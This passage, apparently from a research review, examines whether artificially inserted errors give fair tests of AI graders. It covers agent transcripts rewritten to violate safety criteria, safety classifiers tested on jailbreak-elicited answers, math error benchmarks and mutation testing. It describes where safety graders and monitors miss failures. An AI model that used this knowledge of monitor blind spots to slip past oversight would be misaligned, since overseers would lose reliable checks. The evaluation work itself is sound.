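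Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, extended this kind of testing to agents. In their open-source tool, one model plans changes to a transcript that make the agent break the grading criteria, another model carries them out, and a person can review the result. They applied it to 16 transcripts from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and had to correct 14 by hand. They blame this mainly on the editing model's safety training, which interfered with writing violations. They also edited transcripts to meet the criteria.

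GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each flagged 14 of the 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 11. Gemini accepted only 12 of the 16 transcripts edited to comply, while the other three graders each accepted 15. The paper treats Claude's missed violations and Gemini's rejections of compliant transcripts as different weaknesses, and they may be, but each gap is only three transcripts. The 95% intervals for the violation results overlap, at 41% to 89% for 11 out of 16 and 62% to 98% for 14 out of 16.

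The tool also tests graders on single answers. It rewrote about ten answers from each of two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS, so that the correct verdict reversed. Four graders gave the new verdict 63% of the time on HarmBench and 50% on FORTRESS. When only the spacing or indentation of the HarmBench answers changed, the graders were right between 50% and 62% of the time on average. Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout disrupt graders more than changes in meaning do. But the tool compares each verdict with the expected label, not with the grader's verdict on the original answer, so a grader that misjudged the original could fail the layout test even if the layout had no effect on it.

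Unlike the CriticGPT experiments, none of these five studies included natural failures, so none can show how far its scores overstate recall in use.

### Altered and natural errors in mathematics

Mathematics has large benchmarks of both inserted and naturally occurring errors. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions from PRM800K. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench* from solutions that language models wrote while trying to solve the problems, and had experts mark the earliest error. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes the two benchmarks as complementary.

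| | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the errors | GPT-4o altered correct solutions | Twelve open models made them unprompted |
| Size | 6,216 solutions | 3,400 solutions |
| Problems | Mostly competition level | School to Olympiad level |
| Typical place of the earliest error | Step 8 of 13 | Within the first few steps |
| Human checking | Five volunteers checked 10% of the set | Three to five experts read each solution |
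| Grader's task | Judge every step | Find the earliest wrong step, if any |

In PRMBench, the first error comes, on average, more than halfway through a solution, whereas the errors models make on their own often begin near the start and affect everything after them. PRMBench also covers faults that don't make a solution wrong, such as redundant steps and circular reasoning.

ProcessBench also includes solutions that reach the correct final answer despite a faulty step. Experts found such a step in 3.5% of the correct-answer solutions to school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest set of Olympiad-level problems. A method that corrupts a solution by changing its final answer would never produce these cases.

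On PRMBench, which uses inserted errors, the trained step grader Skywork-PRM-7B scored 65.1, slightly above the 63.6 of QwQ-32B-Preview, a general reasoning model prompted to act as a critic. The Skywork grader fell behind QwQ on the natural errors in ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues found that existing step graders, including Skywork's, generally did worse on that benchmark than prompted general models, of which QwQ was the best open one.

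This result would be expected if step graders had learned to recognise features specific to artificial errors, but there are other explanations. ProcessBench has harder problems, and Zheng and colleagues stress that the step graders failed to generalise beyond the easier ones. The benchmarks also calculate their scores differently. A fairer comparison would use the 1,000 ProcessBench solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, which is also the source of PRM800K's problems, and a second set made by inserting errors into correct solutions to the same problems. Graders could then do the same task on both sets.

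Scores on PRMBench need a further check because its clean solutions are public. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes graders trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench results because their training data may include the original solutions. The same overlap could affect *C2-Faith*, whose solutions also come from PRM800K.

When PRMBench appeared in January 2025, the best model scored 68.8 on it and people scored 83.8. Models and methods for training step graders have changed since then. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had additional large-scale training on labelled steps, still has the best overall result on ProcessBench. A grader trained on automatically inferred step labels scored very low. Natural errors with reliable labels therefore still seem valuable for training.

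They are also expensive, and benchmarks of natural errors are incomplete. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions because fewer than three of five experts could agree. On the hardest problems, the first three experts agreed on 80% of correct solutions but only 48% of faulty ones. The remaining errors are probably clearer than average, so even a score on ProcessBench may overstate how well a grader handles subtle mistakes.

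RM-Bench tests preference models on whole answers. Song and colleagues list it as a set of 1,327 items from synthetic and human sources. A developer can also validate such a benchmark by training language models on the scores of several preference models and checking whether the preference models with higher benchmark results produce better language models. A strong correlation would make the benchmark useful for choosing between preference models, but it wouldn't show which natural failures the chosen one misses.

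### Safety graders on other models and topics

Even when a test uses natural failures, its results may not hold in another setting. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the judgments of four trained safety graders with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models that researchers were trying to make misbehave. The graders' accuracy varied with the model that wrote the answers and with the category of harm, and on average it was only slightly better than chance.

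The low average partly reflects how the researchers chose the answers. To save effort, they had people label only answers that another automated grader had flagged. This excluded plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and every harmful answer that the other grader missed. The variation between models and categories is more useful to someone designing a test. If all the clean answers in a corrupted-and-clean test come from one model, the result may not hold for another model's style. An average over categories can also hide a category where the grader hardly works.

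Using several graders wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. For some kinds of request, the four were almost unanimous and usually wrong.

### From a test score to recall in use

A grader's measured recall depends on which errors the test contains. Suppose a developer tests a medical grader on three types of error: doses ten times too large, answers that contradict themselves, and answers that ignore something the user has said, such as a cold remedy she is taking. The first two are easy to generate by rule, so they make up most of the test and largely determine the measured recall.

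| Type of error | Catch rate | Share of test errors | Share of real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold dose | 99% | 50% | 10% |
| Self-contradiction | 95% | 40% | 20% |
| Ignored detail | 40% | 10% | 70% |

Overall recall is the sum of each type's share multiplied by its catch rate:

- Test: 0.50 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 91.5%
- Real use: 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 56.9%

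The grader is the same in both lines, and every catch rate is correct. Recall falls by more than a third only because the mix is different. If a developer reports catch rates by type, others can recalculate recall for their own mix, which they can't do from a single figure of 91.5%.

Precision falls further when bad answers are rare, as in the earlier dosing example. Suppose the grader also flags 5% of good answers. In a test with 1,000 bad answers and 1,000 good ones, it makes 915 correct flags and 50 false ones, for a precision of 95%. Now suppose 2% of real answers fail. Among 10,000 answers, the grader catches about 114 of the 200 failures and flags 490 of the 9,800 good answers, so precision is 19%. Most of that drop comes from the rarity of failures, since precision would still be only 27% if recall had stayed at 91.5%.

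This calculation assumes that the grader catches natural failures of each type at the same rate as degraded responses of that type. The assumption can fail when errors given the same label differ in difficulty, as the real and injected wrong-variable bugs did in He and colleagues' experiment. If the grader caught only 20% of natural failures in which the response ignored a detail, its recall in use would be 43%. Defining the types more narrowly makes the assumption more likely to hold but leaves fewer examples of each type.

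The test may also omit a type of failure entirely. If 15% of real failures belong to none of the three types, and the other 85% have the mix above, recall could be from 48% to 63%, depending on how much of that 15% the grader catches. Testing more degraded responses of the three types wouldn't narrow that range.

The real mix of failures is hard to estimate. Counting the types among the failures that the grader has flagged overrepresents the types it catches most reliably. In this example, tenfold doses would make up 17% of the flagged failures, self-contradictions 33% and ignored details 49%. Putting those shares into the formula gives a recall of 69%, which is still 12 points too high.

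### How many natural failures a check needs

A developer can test a grader on a sample of natural failures to check whether its catch rate on corrupted answers carries over. If the grader misses a share m of natural failures, the chance that it catches all n in an independent sample is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5%, the chance of catching all of 59 failures is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If the grader does catch all 59, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 5%.

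| To show that the miss rate is below | Failures needed with no miss | Failures needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These bounds are one-sided. Rohlfs and colleagues report two-sided intervals for their severe synthetic cases, and with a two-sided interval, the 5% bound would require 72 catches and no misses.

The failures must be a random sample of the ones that matter. Fifty-nine versions of the same wrong dose provide little more evidence than one, and 59 failures that users complained about may be unusually obvious. The bound also applies only to the miss rate across all types of failure combined. If tenfold doses are a tenth of real failures, a sample of 59 would contain about six, and even if the grader caught all six, its miss rate for that type could still be nearly 40%.

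A grader that catches 57% of failures won't catch 59 in a row, so most developers will estimate a catch rate rather than confirm that it is high. If the grader catches 57 of 100 natural failures, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 67%, which excludes the test's 91.5%.

Finding the failures takes the most work. At a failure rate of 2%, someone would have to read about 2,950 random answers to collect 59. Limiting the sample to answers that the grader flags would save work but exclude every failure the grader missed.

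A developer can read fewer answers by checking all the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest. In the 10,000 answers above, the grader flags about 604 and passes about 9,396, of which 86 are failures. Reading 1,000 of the passed answers would find about nine failures. Scaling nine misses up to all the passed answers gives an estimate of about 85, which with the 114 catches implies a recall of 57%. This estimate is uncertain, because the sample could easily have contained five misses or fifteen by chance, and the 95% interval for recall runs from roughly 41% to 75%. But the developer has read about 1,600 answers instead of 10,000, and even the top of that range is well below the grader's score on the artificial test.

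## Measuring how closely artificial errors resemble genuine ones

Reading 1,600 answers to estimate one grader's recall is slow, and a developer would have to repeat much of the work for the next grader or chatbot version. A set of degraded responses that closely resembled natural failures would reduce that work. Developers can measure the resemblance in five ways: by the mix of error types, by coverage, with a classifier, by the probability of the text, and by how graders perform on both sets. Each requires some natural failures for comparison, but a few dozen may be enough to expose a poor corruption method.

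### The mix of error types

The simplest measure is to sort natural failures and degraded responses into the same categories and compare the share in each category. In the medical grader example, the three types of error made up 50%, 40% and 10% of the test errors but 10%, 20% and 70% of real failures. Half the sum of the absolute differences is (40 + 20 + 60)/2 = 60, so 60% of the test errors would have to change type for the two mixes to match.

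*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) adds mistakes to prompts to imitate people who are learning English, and sets the proportions of four error types (determiners such as "the", prepositions, verbs and spelling) to match those in collections of real learners' writing. A rule can only change words of the right kind, which limits the error rate it can produce. Determiner mistakes alone could not raise the instructions' error rate above about 28%. Similarly, the tenfold rule can't alter an answer that contains no numbers.

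A model asked to insert one type of error may insert another. In *FormalRx* (2026), a paper on translating mathematical statements into a formal language, Claude Sonnet 4 inserted errors from a list of categories, and a second model checked and relabelled them. About 6% of the 56,000 candidates failed this check.

Artificial errors can match the mix of error types in genuine ones perfectly and still be easier to detect. In He and colleagues' experiment, the injected and real bugs were both wrong-variable bugs, yet recall was 56 points lower on the real ones. Comparing the share of each error type also misses repetition, such as when Deshpande and colleagues' answers grew more alike under stronger steering.

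### Coverage

Coverage is the share of natural errors that the corruption method reproduces when run many times at the point where each error occurred. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* reports coverage above 95% for multiplication, but the models it tested recognised far fewer natural errors than injected ones.

High coverage of natural errors is easy to reach with enough runs. If the method produces an error with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 10,000 runs, an error with a probability of only 0.03% has a 95% chance of being covered, yet a training set with one corrupted copy per question would almost never contain it. The probability of each natural error is therefore more informative than whether it appeared at least once.

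Coverage also doesn't account for artificial errors that match no genuine one. A rule that replaced a dose with a random number could eventually generate every wrong dose a chatbot has given, but most of its output would be doses no chatbot would suggest. In ordinary prose, two answers rarely make the same mistake in the same words, so someone has to judge whether the mistakes match.

### Telling artificial errors from natural ones

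A classifier that separates degraded answers from clean ones doesn't test whether the errors are realistic, because it should succeed to some extent even if they are, since only the degraded answers contain errors. CriticGPT's discriminators, which looked for signs of tampering in code, had the same ambiguity.

To test how realistic degraded responses are, a developer trains a classifier to distinguish them from natural failures, using only wrong answers. Both classes should cover the same questions, and all answers to a given question should go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the classifier could use the topic to guess the label.

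The share of artificial errors that have a given property may differ from the share of natural errors that have it. D is the largest such difference across all properties an answer can have. Being flagged by a particular grader is one such property, so the grader's recall on the two sets can differ by at most D.

A classifier that guesses "artificial" whenever an answer has the most revealing property, and sees equal numbers of both kinds, is right with probability

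½ × (share of artificial errors with the property) + ½ × (1 − share of natural errors with it) = (1 + D)/2.

If the best possible classifier could separate an equal mix of artificial and genuine errors with only 55% accuracy, the total variation distance D between them would be 10%, and a grader's recall on the two kinds of error could differ by at most ten points.

A trained classifier may be worse than the best possible one, so an accuracy of 55% shows only that D is at least 10%, and the true value could be much higher. Failure to tell the two sets apart is reassuring only when the classifier is strong and has plenty of examples. The grader's own flag rates sometimes give a tighter lower bound. If it flags 91.5% of artificial errors and 57% of natural ones, D is at least 34.5%, regardless of the classifier's accuracy.

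High accuracy isn't always a bad sign when a classifier is trained to tell degraded responses from natural failures. If the degraded responses use British spelling and the natural failures use American, the classifier could be almost perfect, while a sensible grader would ignore the difference. Having one model paraphrase both sets first would remove some of these cues, although it might also repair some of the errors.

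### How probable the error is

A developer can also measure how likely the chatbot would be to write the degraded answer itself, by running the question and answer through the chatbot's model and recording the probability it gives each token. Realistic errors should have probabilities similar to those of the model's natural failures. In the study of reasoning about sounds, the original model gave its own errors a much higher probability than the artificial ones.

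Averaging token probabilities over the whole answer can hide a very unlikely edit. Suppose an answer has 60 tokens, each with a probability of 80%, and an edit replaces one of them with a token whose probability is 0.01%. The edit makes the answer 8,000 times less likely, but the geometric mean probability per token only falls from 80% to 69%. It is better to measure the probability of the edit itself, such as the probability of "10,000" after "Take". For an omission, the relevant token is the first one after the gap.

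A response may have low probability because its wording is unfamiliar, not because the mistake is unlikely. Correct answers are also probable, so high probability doesn't prove that an error is realistic. The measure also requires access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide. The arguments for this measure and the classifier are sound, but there is little published evidence that either predicts a grader's recall on natural failures.

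### Difficulty and the ranking of graders

The most direct measure is to run several graders on both sets and compare the results. If they catch 95% of artificial dosing errors but 60% of natural ones, the artificial errors are too easy. The order of the graders matters as well, because developers often use a test to choose between them. Suppose five graders come out as follows:

| Grader | Rank on artificial errors | Rank on natural errors | Difference squared |
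|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. With n graders it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 8)/(5 × 24) = 0.6.

A developer who used the artificial test to shortlist two graders would have chosen the right two, but one who took only the top scorer would have ended up with the second-best grader. The test would not help in choosing among the other three, since C leads them on artificial errors and comes last on natural ones. A correlation of 0.6 also doesn't measure recall, so all five graders could catch over 90% of artificial errors and under half of natural ones with exactly these ranks.

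Five graders are also too few for much confidence. Of the 120 ways to rank them, 21 give a correlation of 0.6 or higher, so two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 17.5% of the time. A random ranking would give the correct shortlist one time in ten.

### Mutants and real bugs

Software engineers have studied this problem for much longer. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. Developers then run their test suite, a collection of automatic checks, on every mutant. The suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails, and its mutation score is the share of mutants it kills. A mutant corresponds to a degraded response, and the test suite to the grader.

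Andrews (2005) found that mutants were similar to real faults, while hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. Artificial errors can evidently be too hard to detect as well as too easy. But only one program in that study contained real faults, and a later replication with a different tool found a weak correlation on the same program.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) used 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs, along with 230,000 mutants. For each bug, the paper compared two test suites that differed by a single test, one that detected the bug and one that missed it. If the suite that detected the bug also detected more mutants, the paper counted the bug as coupled to those mutants.

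By this standard, 73% of the bugs were coupled to at least one mutant. For another 32 bugs, a stronger or additional mutation rule would have helped, such as one that swaps two arguments of a function. That left 63 bugs, or 17% by the paper's count, that no obvious rule could imitate:

| What was wrong | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The algorithm was incorrect or needed changing | 37 |
| The program contained code that it shouldn't have | 7 |
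| It called a similar but wrong function | 5 |
| The code was wrong only in its particular context | 4 |
| A calculation went wrong, for example through overflow | 4 |
| The code broke a rule that a library relies on | 3 |
| The fault depended on one specific wrong value | 3 |

The largest group of errors involves a wrong approach to the problem, as with the chatbot that overlooks the cold remedy. Changing one number or word in a good answer is unlikely to reproduce that kind of error.

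Coupling could also be a side effect of running more code. A test that reaches a new part of the program will kill many mutants there, whatever bug it was meant to catch. Tests that ran new code killed 28 additional mutants on average, compared with two for the other tests, 40% of which killed no additional mutants.

Just and colleagues therefore made a second comparison with automatically generated test suites, counting only mutants in code that both suites ran. For 182 of 194 bugs, the suites that caught the bug had significantly higher mutation scores than the suites that missed it. This supports using mutants to compare test suites, but it doesn't mean a suite that kills 90% of mutants will catch 90% of real bugs. The comparison also didn't control for the number of tests, and a larger suite has more chances to catch both mutants and real bugs.

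Coupling has the same weakness as coverage as a measure, because a real fault can be coupled to a mutant even if most mutants are unrealistic. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) examined 32,002 mutants and 144 real faults. About half of the faults had a strongly coupled mutant, but only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a fault.

### Bugs written by language models

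Language models can write mutants that are less mechanical than rule-based ones. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang and Chen, 2024) compared the two kinds on 851 real bugs. Model-written mutants reached a real-bug detection rate of 76%, against 44% for rule-based ones. But the share that didn't compile was 33 percentage points higher, and more of them were duplicates or had no effect.

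SMART, a tool from *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), goes further by showing the model real bugs. The team collected 130,000 real bugs with their fixes. For each piece of code, SMART retrieves the most similar examples and prompts the model to generate new bugs. The team also fine-tuned the model on mutants coupled to real bugs. In one case, SMART retrieved a past bug in which a programmer had confused rows and columns, and the model then generated the same kind of bug in a charting program.

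Wang and colleagues report that the tests that reveal real bugs also killed at least one mutant in 92.6% of cases with SMART, compared with 57.9% for an earlier method, LLMut. Much of this gap arises because LLMut often returned few usable mutants, which gave it fewer chances of a match. The comparison is fairer for Qwen2.5-32B, the model for which the two methods produced the most similar numbers of mutants.

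| Source of real bugs | Method | Mutants | Bug-revealing tests that killed a mutant | Mutants killed by such a test | Average overlap in failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | LLMut | 23,708 | 77.8% | 37.3% | 25.3% |
| Open-source projects | SMART | 23,083 | 92.9% | 42.8% | 29.2% |
| Programming contests | LLMut | 25,265 | 80.6% | 66.0% | 43.0% |
| Programming contests | SMART | 20,828 | 94.5% | 72.4% | 49.6% |

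The last column is the number of tests that fail on both the mutant and the real bug, divided by the geometric mean of the number that fail on each. It is the strictest of the three measures, because a mutant that breaks the whole program would satisfy the others. SMART improved it by only four to seven points. LLMut also used real bugs as examples, though always the same few, so the gain comes from some mixture of better-chosen examples, fine-tuning and splitting the code into smaller pieces. Both methods also put the mutants in the functions where real bugs had occurred, an advantage that a developer would lack.

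Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, show why one measure of resemblance is not enough. They studied 86 real faults in programs that train neural networks, and used two measures of how closely artificial faults, called mutants, resemble them. Coupling strength is the probability that an input exposing the mutant also exposes the real fault. Overlap is the number of inputs that expose both, divided by the number that expose at least one. If ten inputs expose a mutant, 30 expose the real fault, and six expose both, coupling strength is 6/10, or 0.6, but overlap is 6/34, or 0.18.

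For most types of mutant introduced before training, median coupling strength was above 0.5, while median overlap was only 0.15 to 0.25. These types came from studies of real faults, and they were more realistic than changes to the weights of an already trained network. But the two groups also differ in when the fault is introduced, so the basis in real faults may not be the only reason for the greater realism.

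Developers could apply both measures to graders. They would pair a degraded answer with a natural failure on the same question, then see which of 20 or 30 graders catch each one.

### Bugs in easy places

Fuzzers look for security bugs by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with injected bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. Three of the programs also contained 50 publicly reported natural bugs. In those three, the fuzzers found 155 of 204 injected bugs and none of the natural ones.

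Location explains part of the difference. The main injection tool runs the program on a sample input and plants bugs along the path the program takes. As a result, 172 of the 204 injected bugs were at most one step from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Two of the natural bugs lay at least two functions further in.

The score of zero exaggerates the gap, however. Most of the natural bugs needed a memory checker that was switched off, and those in one program needed command-line options that the team hadn't set. In a later experiment, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four known bugs in another program. These programs had also been through years of testing, so the easy natural bugs were probably gone. Similarly, when a developer removes every failure that the current grader flags, the remaining failures will be harder to detect than average.

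The injected bugs also had an artefact that could change the ranking of the fuzzers. Many triggered when part of the input matched a particular number stored in the program. In 24-hour runs, a fuzzer called AFL found 15 of 861 bugs without a list of those numbers and 655 with one. Such a list would be far less useful for natural bugs, which rarely depend on one exact value.

### Harder errors are not necessarily more realistic

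If artificial errors are too easy to detect, a developer may want to make them harder. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents BugFarm, a tool that does this using the detector's attention, the weights that determine how much each token influences the model's processing of the code. BugFarm finds the statements that receive the least attention and prompts a language model to insert bugs only there. It then discards any bug that increases attention to the changed lines.

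Bug detectors missed the synthetic bugs created by Ibrahimzada and colleagues more often than bugs from two other tools, with a false-negative rate up to 40.5% higher. An automatic repair system fixed 28% of them, compared with 36% and 49% of the other tools' bugs. But the researchers used a detector's attention to choose where to place the bugs, and programmers' mistakes don't arise that way. The bugs are best suited to finding which errors a detector misses, and the researchers offer them as a supplement to real bugs.

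Kiele and Saad (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, gave a language model the existing tests and asked for bugs that would pass them. This took less computation per confirmed bug, but the bugs were about as subtle as those from the other methods, judged by how many tests in a larger set they failed. A developer could similarly ask for unsafe answers that the current grader accepts. That would efficiently find errors the grader misses, but it wouldn't show how often real answers contain them. Even if graders caught 57% of both artificial and natural errors, they might miss quite different kinds in each group.

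### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A test suite gives a more definite result than a grader. Developers can run a mutant and see whether its output has changed, but someone has to judge whether an edited answer is worse. Just and colleagues also removed every test that failed on the correct program, so their suites raised no false alarms on it. A grader may flag the clean answer too, a problem that doesn't arise with mutation scores.

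Mutation testing also assumes that programmers write nearly correct code, so that a small change can resemble a real mistake. That assumption may not hold for chatbots, which can give an answer that is fluent throughout but wrong from its first premise. An ordinary test suite isn't trained on mutants, so the results of Just and colleagues are evidence about whether artificial errors make a fair test, but not about whether they make good training data.

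### When a degraded response can stand in for a natural failure

Artificial errors are most likely to work when the error is local and checkable. If a grader catches a wrong dose by comparing it with the correct one, how the error was produced hardly matters. Tests on code and summaries support this. Most of the bugs in Just and colleagues' study were coupled to small edits, and the largest group of uncoupled bugs was incorrect algorithms. Goyal and Durrett's rule-based edits worked for the garbled facts in CNN/Daily Mail summaries but not for the invented ones in XSum. It is still an inference that the same condition applies to safety graders.

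The types of error should also come from observed failures. SMART gives some support for this in code, but it changed several things at once and improved overlap only modestly. The wrong-variable bugs show that artificial errors of the right type can still differ from genuine ones.

Training rewards any feature that separates the two classes, so matching authorship and style should remove cues unrelated to the error. The evidence for this is limited. When Xie and colleagues matched the style of genuine replies, one test score rose and another fell, and both tests used artificial hallucinations.

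Finally, the error should be plausible in its context. The evidence for this is the most consistent, since bug detectors, models checking their own arithmetic and fuzzers all found injected errors too easily when they were in unnatural places. It is still indirect, because none of those experiments compared the same errors in different places.

The cold-remedy failure shows how a developer might try to meet all four conditions. The developer asks the chatbot how much paracetamol to take for a headache, without mentioning the remedy, and it correctly answers "Take 1,000 mg". That answer becomes the negative for the question in which the user says she is already taking a full dose. The chatbot wrote it in its usual style, nobody asked for a bad answer, and the developer has seen the mistake before and can check it. But real failures may mention the cold remedy and still recommend the tablets,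 whereas these negatives would never mention it. A classifier trained to tell the two kinds of wrong answer apart could reveal that difference before the developer relies on the negatives.
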